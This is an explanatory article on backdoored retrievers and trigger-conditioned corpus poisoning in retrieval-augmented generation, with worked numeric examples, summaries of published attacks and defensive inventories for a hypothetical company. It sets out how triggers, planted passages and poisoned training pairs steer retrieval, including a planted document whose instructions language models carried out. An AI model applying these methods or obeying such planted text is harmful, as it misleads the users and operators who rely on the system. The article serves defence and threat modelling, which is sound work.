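# Backdoored retrievers and trigger-activated poisoning of retrieval pipelines

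## How passage retrieval works and what a hidden trigger in it does

Passage retrieval is the task of finding the few passages in a large collection of texts that are relevant to a query. Search engines and question-answering systems depend on it. It is now also used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Facebook's AI research group introduced RAG in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026) to supply facts that are newer or more specialised than the model's training data.

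Besides the language model, such a system depends on a corpus of passages and a retriever, the model that scores passages against a query and returns the best-scoring few. An attacker who tampers with the corpus or the retriever can choose what goes into the prompt. Some attacks do this only for queries that contain a particular word, name, topic or kind of mistake, so an operator who tests the system with ordinary questions finds nothing wrong.

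### From a question to the top passages

A dense retriever uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar texts have vectors that are close together. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) used two of these models, a query encoder for the questions and a passage encoder for the corpus. Some retrievers use one model for both. The similarity score of a query and a passage is the inner product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying each pair of matching coordinates and adding up the results.

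Their vectors had 768 coordinates, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a town's website answers questions from a corpus of three passages, with these invented vectors:

- the library's opening hours: (0.9, 0.3)
- a history of the library building: (0.7, 0.4)
- an advertisement for loans: (0.1, 0.9)

A visitor asks when the library opens on Sunday, and the query encoder turns the question into (1.0, 0.2). The scores are then:

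- opening hours: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.96
- history: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.78
- loan advertisement: 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. With k = 2, it answers the visitor's question with the passages on the opening hours and the history.

The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the operator can compute them once, in advance, and store them in an index, a data structure built for finding the nearest vectors fast. This makes the method practical. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. Computing the vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and the system then answered 995 questions a second on a 2020 server. According to Mu and colleagues, most systems had moved by 2026 to hybrid search, which combines dense vectors with older keyword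 matching.

Encoding the question and the passage separately makes retrieval fast, but the score can reflect only what each vector has kept. Many pipelines therefore add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the short list. The reranker is usually a cross-encoder, which *RocketQA* (2020) describes as less efficient than a pair of encoders but more capable. A cross-encoder is far too slow to run over millions of passages, so it reorders only those the retriever returns and cannot recover a passage that missed the top-k.

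Finally, a program combines the question and the selected passages into one prompt. In this basic arrangement, the language model receives no text from the passages that weren't selected. Newer agents search several times and write their own follow-up queries, so a bad passage from the first search can also skew the second query.

### How training puts the vectors in place

The encoders start as general language models and learn their geometry from pairs of questions and correct passages. For a question q, its correct passage p⁺ and a set of wrong passages p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻, Karpukhin and colleagues minimised a contrastive loss, where s stands for the similarity score:

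L = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / ( exp s(q, p⁺) + exp s(q, p₁⁻) + … + exp s(q, pₙ⁻) ) ]

The numerator grows with the score of the correct passage. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every passage in the comparison, so the fraction is the correct passage's share of the total and lies between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm turns a share near 1 into a loss near 0 and a small share into a large loss. Training can lower the loss by pulling the question towards its correct passage or by pushing it away from the wrong ones, called negatives.

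In the library example, the passage giving the opening hours is the correct one. The three exponentials are 2.61, 2.18 and 1.32, so the correct passage's share is 2.61 / 6.12 = 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. Training pushes the query and each negative apart with a strength equal to that negative's share, which is 0.36 for the history and 0.22 for the advertisement. It pulls the query and the correct passage together with a strength of 0.57, the share the correct passage still lacks. The history affects training more than the advertisement does because it scores nearly as high as the correct passage.

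Negatives are easy to find, since almost every passage is wrong for a given question, but the choice of negatives affects retrieval a good deal. In-batch negatives are the correct passages for other questions processed in the same training step. Hard negatives are wrong passages that look right, like the history of the library. Karpukhin and colleagues found theirs with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, by taking high-scoring passages that did not contain the answer. They measured how often at least one of the top five passages held the answer to a development question from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With seven negatives per question, drawing them from the same batch raised that rate from 42.6% to 51.1%. A larger batch, with 127 negatives per question, raised it to 55.8%, and adding one hard negative per question raised it to 65.8%.

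Those figures date from 2020, but the loss is still in use. Long and colleagues, whose 2024 attack is described below, call it widely adopted, and an attack from September 2026 uses the same form in training. The loss is useful to an attacker because it has no term for truth, so it brings together whatever the training data pairs up.

### What a backdoor changes

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a rare token that ordinary users almost never type, or something natural such as a common name, a topic, or a type of spelling or grammar mistake. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in work on language models from inserted tokens, which can look out of place, towards triggers based on meaning, which blend into normal input. A query is triggered if it contains the trigger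 and clean otherwise.

In the library example, the trigger is the name of the town. Because the name carries meaning, adding it to the question changes the vector even in an encoder without a backdoor, for example from (1.0, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.6), but the passages stay in the same order. If an attacker further trains the query encoder, they can pair ordinary questions with their correct passages, and questions containing the town's name with the loan advertisement, marked as correct. The ordinary pairs keep the question without the trigger at (1.0, 0.2), while the other pairs move the question with the trigger to (0.2, 1.0).

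| Passage | Clean query, both encoders (1.0, 0.2) | Triggered query, honest encoder (0.8, 0.6) | Triggered query, backdoored encoder (0.2, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| History | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Loan advertisement | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

Shifting one vector has moved the advertisement to first place. With k = 2, the shift also drops the opening hours from the retrieved passages, so no reranker can recover them. Scores for the clean query are unchanged, and so are the results of any benchmark made only of clean queries.

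The size of the shift can help show whether a retriever has a backdoor. *RAGLeak* (2026) added an emoji to questions from three datasets to trigger a backdoor in the language model that depends little on the retriever. The query vectors with and without the emoji were nearly identical, with mean similarities above 0.998, and the top three passages stayed the same for 80% to 86% of the questions. A light trigger should have about that much effect on a retriever without a backdoor, so a jump like the one in the last column of the table would be odd.

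Two numbers describe a backdoored retriever. Clean accuracy is its performance on queries without the trigger, such as the share for which the top-k contains a passage with the answer. Attack success rate is the share of triggered queries on which the attacker gets the intended result, and interpreting it requires knowing k and the stage of the pipeline at which it was measured. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to favour planted passages when a question contains grammar mistakes, and counted a success whenever at least one planted passage reached the top-k. With the same model and passages, the rate on Natural Questions was 19% for the top 5 and 46% for the top 50. These rates don't measure how often a language model would have repeated the planted content. Other work counts only wrong final answers, which is a stricter test because a planted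 passage can reach the prompt without changing the answer.

### Two families of attack

In the first family, the attacker alters the model. The clearest case requires no change to the corpus. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) assumes a victim who downloads a checkpoint (a saved set of model weights), builds an index over trusted documents and runs everything locally. The attacker trains the model on the sum of two losses, an ordinary one on clean questions and a malicious one on questions that contain the trigger. The passage that the attack promotes can be a document the victim already owns. The same kind of model can also rank useful evidence low or keep an agent searching longer than necessary.

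Other attackers in this family both alter the model and plant passages. Long and colleagues added grammar mistakes to the questions and passages in part of the training data, but left every question paired with its true passage. The retriever learned to match questions containing mistakes with passages containing mistakes, and the planted passages also contained mistakes.

In the second family, the attacker leaves the retriever unmodified and builds a passage around the trigger. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, searched for a text that scores high against questions containing a chosen name and low against the same questions without it. They did this by minimizing the average of the score without the name minus the score with it. They call the result a backdoor attack because it behaves like one, but "trigger-conditioned passage" is more exact because no model has been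 altered.

Suppose the attacker in the library example plants a fourth passage with the vector (0.5, 0.9) and leaves the encoder unmodified. For the question without the town's name, the passage scores 0.68 and ranks third, so a top-2 search doesn't return it. Adding the town's name moves the question's vector to (0.8, 0.6) even in an unmodified encoder, and the planted passage exploits this shift. It now scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94 and ranks above the opening hours passage, which scores 0.90.

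This also limits the method. The gap between the two scores is 0.26 for the planted passage and 0.34 for the loan advertisement, but the honest encoder still ranks the advertisement last because rank also depends on the competing passages. A trigger that hardly moves the query, like the emoji in *RAGLeak*, would raise such a passage's score very little. Filling a passage with the trigger word is not enough either. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried simple repetition, the passage never reached the top-k.

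The two families are mathematically similar. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack called BadRAG that uses the same contrastive scheme, with triggered queries as the positives and normal queries as the negatives. The optimisation changes the model's weights in one family and the words of a passage in the other, which affects where a defender needs to look. Deleting the fourth passage ends the attack on the unaltered retriever, but a retriever with altered weights can do harm even when the corpus is clean.

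Research has concentrated on attacks that poison the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack. In 42 of them, the attacker starts by poisoning the stored knowledge, and in five by manipulating the query, the ranking or the retriever. The division is not exact, since the survey classes at least one attack on a retriever's fine-tuning as knowledge poisoning, but the imbalance is large enough to remain if such cases are reclassified.

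### Poisoning without a trigger

Not all corpus poisoning waits for a trigger, and two older kinds are easy to confuse with the attacks above.

One kind of attack targets fixed questions. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts that the retriever will return for that question and that will make a language model give the false answer. With five such texts per question in a corpus of about 2.7 million, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. This kind of attack can fail to affect even related questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that under one variant of a later attack the system still answered a related question correctly, and it introduces a second variant to overcome that limit. A trigger, by contrast, is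 meant to work in any query that contains it, including queries the attacker never thought of, whatever the rest of the wording.

The other kind of attack targets all queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for passages with the highest average score over a set of questions, again without changing the retriever. On Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs, a single passage reached the top 20 for more than 75% of test questions. On the four retrievers trained with labelled pairs, a single passage did so for at most 2.4% of questions, and the attack needed many more passages. The 2026 survey lists newer methods that also aim to create passages that are retrieved across unseen queries and domains.

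An attack that makes a passage turn up for unrelated questions is easy to detect, because it lowers ordinary accuracy and users soon notice the passage. Long and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring a trigger. Testers can find poisoning aimed at one question only if their test happens to include that question. To find a triggered attack, they have to guess the trigger word.

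## Listing who can alter the model, the passages and the feedback

Before guessing at trigger words, an operator can rule out many attacks by listing who can change each part of the system that affects what the retriever returns. Someone who can edit a wiki page but not the model needs a different attack from someone who supplied the model.

| Part | Who can usually write to it | What an attacker gains | Check that applies |
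|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint of the retriever or reranker | Its publisher, whoever trained an earlier version, anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Control over how the model scores queries, including a hidden trigger | Compare it with a reference model and scan it for triggers |
| Fine-tuning pairs | Staff, labelling contractors, publishers of public datasets | A trigger that the model learns during the operator's own training | Audit the pairs before training |
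| Corpus | Authors and editors of the documents, owners of any website the operator copies | Passages that surface for chosen queries and put false claims or instructions in the prompt | Search the corpus for passages tied to trigger words |
| Agent memory | The agent, and through it the users it talks to and the pages it reads | Records that come back in later tasks | Test the agent over several searches and sessions |
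| Click logs | Every user, and any program posing as one | Higher ranks for chosen passages, if a ranker trains on clicks | Examine the clicks before training and test the ranker afterwards |
| Prompt templates | Staff, and anyone whose shared prompt they copy | A trigger phrase in every query built from the template | Run the same queries with and without the template |

An agent's memory stores notes from earlier tasks, and the agent searches them much as a retriever searches a corpus. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in this memory to affect later retrieval, planning or actions.

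A click log records which results users opened, and it matters here only if the operator trains on it. An operator who treats each click as a sign that the passage suited the query lets every visitor contribute training pairs. Someone who repeatedly searches for one product name and always clicks the same passage then supplies the product name as a trigger and the passage as its target.

Prompt templates belong in the inventory but are easy to forget. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called AIP, in which the attacker writes an instruction containing a rare but natural phrase and plants passages to go with it. Users who copy the instruction set off the attack without typing anything odd themselves. The software that turns files into passages also belongs in the inventory, under the corpus. PhantomText, a toolkit in the survey by Xu and colleagues,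 hides its payload in the data-loading path, where the person who approved the document may never look.

Most of the attacks in that survey start by poisoning stored knowledge, but only four of its 56 defence papers are mainly about the integrity and provenance of that knowledge. Operators therefore get little help from published defences in controlling what enters the corpus, and restricting who can write to it is largely up to them.

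### Why access decides the attack

A retriever can return only passages that are in its corpus, so an attacker who controls only the model can choose among existing texts but can't add a false claim or an instruction. Many retriever backdoors therefore rely on a planted passage. The grammar-mistake attack by Long and colleagues needs one, and so do two other attacks from 2024 that Xu and colleagues describe in *Backdoor in the Loop*. TrojanRAG ties triggers to malicious passages, and Backdoored Retrievers sends every query about a chosen topic to one document with instructions for the language model. These attackers must be able to alter the corpus as well as either the model or its training data.

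Write access to the corpus can be hard to get. In one example, the victim indexes published scientific papers or official technical documentation, and the attacker can obtain the same documents but can't change the victim's copy. Xu and colleagues, who give this example, avoid the obstacle with an attack that needs only the checkpoint.

Such an attacker still has to know something about the corpus, because the method uses training passages from documents the attacker expects the victim to have. Those documents are easy to predict for public documentation and much harder for a private archive. The attacker can also cause harm only through existing documents, though retrieving a withdrawn safety notice or the manual for the wrong machine can still cause a lot of harm.

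An attacker with access only to the corpus has to build a trigger-conditioned passage. Tran and colleagues call this attack a test-time backdoor. Having the retriever's weights helps a great deal, and two attacks in their survey, Phantom and AgentPoison, assume that the attacker has them.

An inventory of write access should also note who can read the model. If a company runs a well-known public checkpoint unchanged, outsiders who learn which one it is can practise on an exact copy. Keeping the name secret helps only somewhat, because Tran and colleagues also list methods that don't need the weights. These methods build natural-looking passages based on which passages the retriever tends to rank highly in use.

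### How embedding models spread through public hubs

Teams commonly reuse public checkpoints because training a retriever is expensive, according to Xu and colleagues. They get them from model hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, as noted in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. A team downloads a checkpoint, fine-tunes it on its own questions and passages, and may then publish the result for others to download and train further.

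Both retrievers in *Backdoor in the Loop* have this kind of history. One began as E5, a 2022 embedding model. Xu and colleagues further trained a checkpoint supplied by the developers of Agentic-R, a 2026 method for training retrievers to serve search agents. The other was a version of Contriever, which Xu and colleagues first adapted to search agents with a round of clean training.

When Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored retriever further on clean pairs, the backdoor kept working. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own trusted data has removed any backdoor. The inventory needs to list the earlier models that the downloaded model was built from, as well as its latest publisher.

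The list may have gaps. Plexal and GCSCC (2026), the latter a cyber-security centre at Oxford University, found that organisations increasingly rely on libraries, cloud services and AI models outside their direct control, which makes provenance hard to trace. According to *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, published models have no strong assurances of provenance. A model card, the description that accompanies a model on a hub, doesn't guarantee where the model came from. An attacker can take over a publisher's account or open one with a similar name.

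OWASP also warns about the components and services that developers combine with a model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, so a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model. Attackers can also compromise a model through services that merge models or convert them to another file format. OWASP's examples include an attack of this kind published by the security firm HiddenLayer. Each adapter, merge and conversion therefore needs its own line in the inventory.

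### What provenance controls establish

Four controls are common on hubs, and they answer questions about where a file came from or whether it contains hostile code.

- **Hashes.** A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A match shows that the operator has the same file as the one the publisher listed. It gives no protection if the publisher is the attacker.
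- **Signatures.** According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, the hub puts a "Verified" badge on an uploaded change that carries a valid signature. The signature ties the change to the holder of a particular key. The hub also lets organisations restrict which members can upload, so that one stolen account doesn't expose everything.
- **Safe file formats.** Pickle, long the default format for weights in the PyTorch software, can run code when someone loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* recommends trusted publishers and signed changes as precautions. Safetensors is a newer format made to avoid this danger.
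- **Malware scans.** Hugging Face scans every file each time someone uploads a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning is not the same as a pass.

The hub also shows results from outside scanners, including one from the security firm JFrog that looks for malicious behaviour in model files. The scanner's developers try to limit false alarms because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside a weights file is not always malicious.

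A retriever can be backdoored without any added code, by changing only its weights. In the library example, the clean encoder and the one that retrieves a loan advertisement in response to the town's name could have the same architecture, file format and file size. Both could pass a malware scan, and if the attacker published the altered encoder, its hash and signature would also be valid.

These controls are still worth having. A recorded hash stops anyone from swapping the file between testing and use, and without it a behavioural test is weak evidence about the model in service. OWASP recommends a signed list of software components, adversarial testing of the model for its intended use, and signatures and hashes to make up for weak provenance. It adds that developers can fine-tune a model to get past published benchmarks.

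The newest edition of the OWASP list came out on August 3, 2026. OWASP (2026) maps the risks to frameworks from NIST, the American standards agency, and others. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply-chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. The poisoning entry now includes subverted fine-tuning, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), and a separate OWASP list covers agents that have tools and memory. A backdoored retriever with a planted passage falls under several of these entries, so an organisation that gives each entry to a different team should make one person responsible for the whole pipeline.

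### Whether it has happened outside research

People upload harmful models to hubs. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a group of flagged models on Hugging Face, 95% of them built with PyTorch. One, called goober2, used pickle to try to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone at a remote computer run commands on the machine that loaded the file. The motive is unclear, because many of the flagged models seem to have come from a South Korean research network, and security researchers may have made them.

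PoisonGPT is closer to a retriever backdoor, although it was not a retriever. Its makers changed a language model's weights directly so that it would spread false information, put it on Hugging Face, and published an account of how they had hidden it. OWASP counts this as an actual attack that got past the hub's safety features, and it shows that a model with altered weights can reach a public hub.

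The published retriever backdoors are laboratory demonstrations. Xu and colleagues, for example, used standard question sets and retrievers, with no real users or production systems. OWASP's 2025 supply-chain entry lists several real incidents, including a compromised PyTorch dependency and attacks on servers running the Ray software, but no backdoored retriever.

Such attacks may be rare, because an attacker who can get a company to load a file may gain more from malicious code than from a skewed search result. Editing a web page that the company indexes also takes much less effort than training a good embedding model and waiting for the right victim to download it.

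Xu and colleagues take the opposite view and call the retriever supply chain "already exploitable in practice". Teams already download checkpoints from strangers, which is all the attack needs. A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because a search that goes wrong for one product name looks like an ordinary bug, and few people would report it as an attack.

OWASP ran into a similar problem with its 2026 ranking, which gave a vote of practitioners 75% of the weight and 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model contains instructions that redirect it, stayed first despite few recorded incidents. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's explanation is that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach the databases. Few operators look for retriever backdoors, so that explanation can't apply to them, but in both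 cases incident counts are a poor measure of risk.

On this evidence, planted passages are a more likely threat than an altered model for most operators, because far more people can write to a typical corpus than to a model. An altered checkpoint deserves equal attention when its publisher is unknown or when retrieving a wrong passage could cause serious harm.

### An inventory for one company

A hypothetical company sells heating systems. Its support assistant uses a downloaded embedding model to search 30,000 internal documents and a nightly copy of a public wiki. Anyone with a free account can edit the wiki's 4,000 pages about the company's products. The company stores clicks but does not train any model on them, and the assistant keeps no memory between conversations.

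| Part | Who can write to it now | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The laboratory that trained the original, and a private account that fine-tuned and uploaded this version | Record the hash and compare the model with the laboratory's original |
| Fine-tuning pairs | Unknown, because the model card doesn't name the dataset | Test the model, since nobody can inspect the data |
| Internal documents | 600 employees with named accounts | Keep the version history and review unusual edits |
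| Public wiki | Anyone | Hold new edits for review and search the pages for passages tied to product names |
| Prompt template | Two engineers, who copied part of it from a forum | Rewrite the copied part |
| Agent memory | Nobody, because there is none | None |
| Click logs | Every user | None while nothing trains on clicks |

The greatest danger in this table is that the owner of the private account could also open a wiki account, and would then have everything needed for a backdoor with a planted passage. Even without editing the wiki, this person can read it and could train the model to promote an existing page, such as the instructions for a discontinued boiler. The internal documents are a harder target because an outsider doesn't know what they contain.

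Switching to the laboratory's original model removes the private account and the unknown dataset from the inventory, but loses some accuracy if the fine-tuning was useful. The wiki stays as open as before, so an outsider who learns which public model the company runs can still craft a passage for a product name on their own computer and paste it into a page. The nightly copy will put it in the index within a day. Having 30,000 internal documents offers little protection, since *PoisonedRAG* succeeded with a handful of texts in a far larger corpus. A review before each copy would help more, and the company could also keep the wiki in a separate index that the assistant searches only when the internal documents have no answer.

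The entry for click logs will need revising as soon as the company trains a ranker on them, and the checkpoint entry will need an update whenever someone installs a new version.

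## Checking the data a retriever is fine-tuned on

Suppose the heating company replaces the private account's checkpoint with the laboratory's original model. Search gets a little worse, so an engineer fine-tunes the model in-house on 8,000 pairs of questions and correct passages from the support staff, 12,000 from a labelling contractor and 20,000 from a public dataset of forum questions about heating. The company now controls the model, the software and the training, but it can still end up with a backdoored retriever because whoever wrote the pairs influences which texts the model learns to place close together.

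An attacker who supplies training pairs has less control than one who publishes a checkpoint. They can't choose the loss or the negatives, and most of the training set comes from other people.

### Grammar mistakes on both sides of a pair

The grammar-mistake attack by Long and colleagues (preprint 2024, published 2025) works entirely through data. The researchers compiled 1,037 substitutions, such as a wrong preposition or a plural in place of a singular, from student essays annotated with 27 types of error. They applied these substitutions about as often as the students had, changing up to a tenth of the words in a sentence, in both questions and passages. Every question kept its correct passage, so all the labels were true, which makes this a clean-label attack.

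The library example shows why a retriever learns to match texts by their grammar mistakes. In that example, the correct passage scored 0.96, the two wrong ones scored 0.78 and 0.28, and the loss was 0.85. We can add a third coordinate to every vector, which is 1 for a text with grammar mistakes and 0 for a text without. If the question and its correct passage both contain mistakes and the wrong passages don't, the new coordinate adds 1 × 1 to the correct passage's score, raising it to 1.96, and adds nothing to the others. The correct passage's share of the total rises from 0.43 to 0.67, and the loss drops to 0.40.

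The loss has halved even though the model has learned nothing about opening hours. Training favours any change in the weights that lowers the loss, so it tends to produce a feature like this coordinate when the pairs allow it. A real encoder would spread the feature over many of the 768 coordinates, with the same effect on the score.

After training, the feature works for texts on any subject. The attacker plants passages that contain grammatical mistakes, and a similar mistake in a user's query raises all their scores. An ungrammatical version of the loan advertisement would score 0.28 + 1 = 1.28, while the opening hours, which the library's staff wrote correctly, would stay at 0.96. In one of the paper's examples, the retriever returned a passage about a DVD commentary for a badly worded question about whom the singer Jessica Simpson had married.

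The planted text doesn't have to resemble the rest of the corpus. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) planted 100 film reviews containing mistakes among 210,000 Wikipedia passages in a smaller test, reported in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation*, the first version of the study. At least one review reached the top 25 results for 14.5% of the ungrammatical questions, compared with 11.8% when the planted texts came from Wikipedia.

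### Results and a missing control

For the main experiment, Long and colleagues trained the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues on five question sets and poisoned 20% of the training pairs with grammatical mistakes. They then added such mistakes to 10,000 of the roughly 21 million Wikipedia passages, or 0.048% of the corpus. The table gives the share of ungrammatical questions for which the retriever returned at least one of these 10,000 passages.

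| Question set | Training questions | In the top 5 | In the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuratedTREC | 1,100 | 8.79% | 31.12% |
| WebQuestions | 2,400 | 12.50% | 35.29% |
| Natural Questions | 58,900 | 18.92% | 46.04% |
| TriviaQA | 60,400 | 41.89% | 73.49% |
| SQuAD | 70,100 | 52.22% | 74.02% |

For questions without mistakes, the top-5 rate stayed below 1.5% in every set. The attack worked better on the larger sets, perhaps because a fifth of 70,000 pairs provides far more training examples than a fifth of 1,100. Size can't be the whole reason, since Natural Questions and TriviaQA are about the same size but the rate on one is more than double the rate on the other.

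The attack requires inserting 10,000 passages into someone else's index, which is a lot of text even though it is a tiny fraction of the corpus. Retrieving any one of them counts as a success, so an attacker who wants to spread one particular message would have to write it into many of those passages.

Even a retriever trained on clean pairs might match ungrammatical questions to ungrammatical passages a little, simply because both contain odd wording. Measuring this effect would require testing such a retriever on the same ungrammatical questions and planted passages. The paper doesn't report that test for the five sets above, where it tests the clean retriever only on clean questions.

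An appendix does report it for Contriever:

| Planted passage in the | Clean Contriever | Backdoored Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.38% | 3.19% |
| Top 5 | 1.56% | 8.86% |
| Top 10 | 3.45% | 15.90% |
| Top 25 | 8.86% | 35.54% |

So a clean retriever does return some of the planted passages, but the backdoored one returns them four to eight times as often. If the main experiment had a similar ratio, most of its success came from the backdoor, though it is unknown how much of the 18.92% on Natural Questions would have occurred anyway. On WebQuestions, the top-5 rate for ungrammatical questions ranged from 3% to 60% depending on which negatives the researchers used in training. Wording alone can't explain that range, which is some further evidence that the backdoor had an effect.

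### Why hard negatives strengthened the trigger

The victim chooses the negatives, so Long and colleagues tried several combinations. A planted passage reached the top 50 for 35.29% of the ungrammatical WebQuestions queries with in-batch and hard negatives together, and for 82.73% with hard negatives alone.

The make-up of each batch explains this. According to Long and colleagues, each batch in the main experiment held 128 questions, each with its correct passage and one hard negative. Each question was therefore compared with 127 passages belonging to other questions and 128 hard negatives. With a fifth of the pairs poisoned, about 25 of the 127 passages contained planted mistakes. The hard negatives contained none because they came from the unaltered corpus.

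In the library example, suppose the history of the building also contains mistakes. The third coordinate raises the history's score from 0.78 to 1.78, and the loss falls only to 0.70 instead of 0.40. If the advertisement contains mistakes too, all three scores rise by 1, the shares return to their original values, and the loss returns to 0.85. Matching mistakes with mistakes therefore lowers the loss only if at least one of the wrong passages has no mistakes.

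To test this explanation, the researchers removed the poisoned passages from the negatives and left everything else in the batch.

| Negatives for each question | Planted passage in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 14.71% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 25.69% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 32.92% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard, poisoned ones removed | 72.69% |
| 128 hard | 82.73% |

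Removing the ungrammatical negatives more than doubled the success rate in the mixed setting, which supports the explanation. But the second row has no ungrammatical negatives either, and its rate is only 25.69%. Hard negatives also seem to contribute, probably because they are on the same subject as the question. When the wrong passages are about unrelated subjects, the model can identify the correct one by topic alone, and the loss is already small. With hard negatives it needs another way to tell the passages apart, and the grammatical mistakes provide one. The paper doesn't test this effect separately.

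Training on only hard negatives also makes the attack easier to notice, because planted passages then reached the top 50 for 41% of the questions that contained no mistakes.

Hard negatives improve accuracy considerably and are still worth using, but these results are a reason to keep in-batch negatives alongside them. An engineer could also draw some of the hard negatives from the same source as the pair. If everything from the forum dataset has the same peculiarity, that peculiarity no longer helps to pick out the correct passage. The difference between 72.69% and 32.92% suggests that this would weaken this kind of trigger, but no one has tried it as a defence, and a rate of 33% would still leave the attacker with a working backdoor.

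### One document for a whole topic

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used some false labels and got a much stronger effect. Their attacker supplies a fine-tuning dataset and one document for the corpus. The document contains instructions for the language model, for example to recommend a meal-delivery service. Some of the training pairs are correctly labeled. In the others, this document is labeled as the correct answer to questions about a chosen topic.

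The victim follows common practice by fine-tuning only the query encoder of GTE, a public embedding model, and keeping the document encoder fixed. The planted document's vector therefore stays the same, while training moves the vectors of questions about the topic towards it. In the library example, the town's name similarly moved the question towards the loan advertisement.

The researchers tried two topics. Questions about Alzheimer's disease nearly always contain the word "Alzheimer", while questions about nutrition share no such keyword. For comparison, they also tested an unmodified retriever with a small set of planted passages written to fit the topic. The table gives the share of questions on the topic for which a planted document ranked first.

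| Topic and corpus | Planted passages, unmodified retriever | Poisoned training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 3,633 medical documents | 63% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, over 5 million documents | 17% | 99% |
| Nutrition, 3,633 medical documents | 14% | 97% |
| Nutrition, over 5 million documents | 6% | 98% |

After poisoned training, the size of the corpus and the vagueness of the topic hardly mattered. Embedding models already place questions on the same topic close together, so training only has to move an existing group of questions to a fixed point. Grammar mistakes are harder to use as triggers because the model first has to learn to represent them, and the passages it must match them with cover every subject.

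The final answers depended on the language model. Llama-3 and Mistral carried out the planted instruction for 91% to 100% of the questions. Vicuna did so for 17% to 92%, and its rate was lowest when the prompt contained ten documents, which left more other text alongside the instruction. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The retrieval rates don't depend on the language model.

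On questions outside the targeted topic, the poisoned retrievers were about as precise as one fine-tuned on clean data. Clop and Teglia don't give the share of training pairs they poisoned, so a defender can't tell from their results how large a cluster of false pairs to look for. They tested one embedding model and no defences.

### Renamed variables in code search

A later attack combines true labels with a trigger word. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked with a retriever that finds Python code for a request written in English. They chose a common word, such as "file", and in every training pair whose request contained it, they gave one variable or function in the code an unusual new name. The code still did what the request asked for.

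They then planted ten insecure pieces of code with the unusual name in a collection of about 22,000. For three trigger words, each present in 6% to 8% of requests, planted code reached the top five results for 37% to 51% of the triggered requests, compared with less than 4% for two older methods. When GPT-4o wrote programs from the ten best results, 29% to 41% of the programs had a vulnerability, compared with 18% without an attack. Another language model judged the programs. When checked against human reviewers on 100 programs, it recognised only 77% of the safe ones as safe, so the vulnerability rates are rough.

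In this study the attacker trains and publishes the retriever, so they can alter every pair that contains the word "file". A supplier who contributes half of the dataset could alter only their own pairs. The model would still learn to connect "file" with ordinary code from the other half, so the backdoor link would probably be weaker. The poisoned pairs would look the same in either case, so they are useful for judging a data audit.

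### Choosing checks that don't depend on false labels

None of these studies tested a way to find poisoned training pairs. Long and colleagues tested defences on users' questions and on the planted passages, and Li and colleagues ran three detectors on the planted code in the collection. The checks below are therefore reasonable but unproven. The table lists what each should find if the attacker does exactly what these papers describe.

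| Check | Grammar mistakes | One document for a topic | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each passage with its original | Altered passages | Nothing, if the attacker supplied the original | Altered code |
| Ask reviewers if the passage answers the question | Nothing | False pairs | Nothing |
| Count the questions assigned to each passage | Nothing | The planted document | Nothing |
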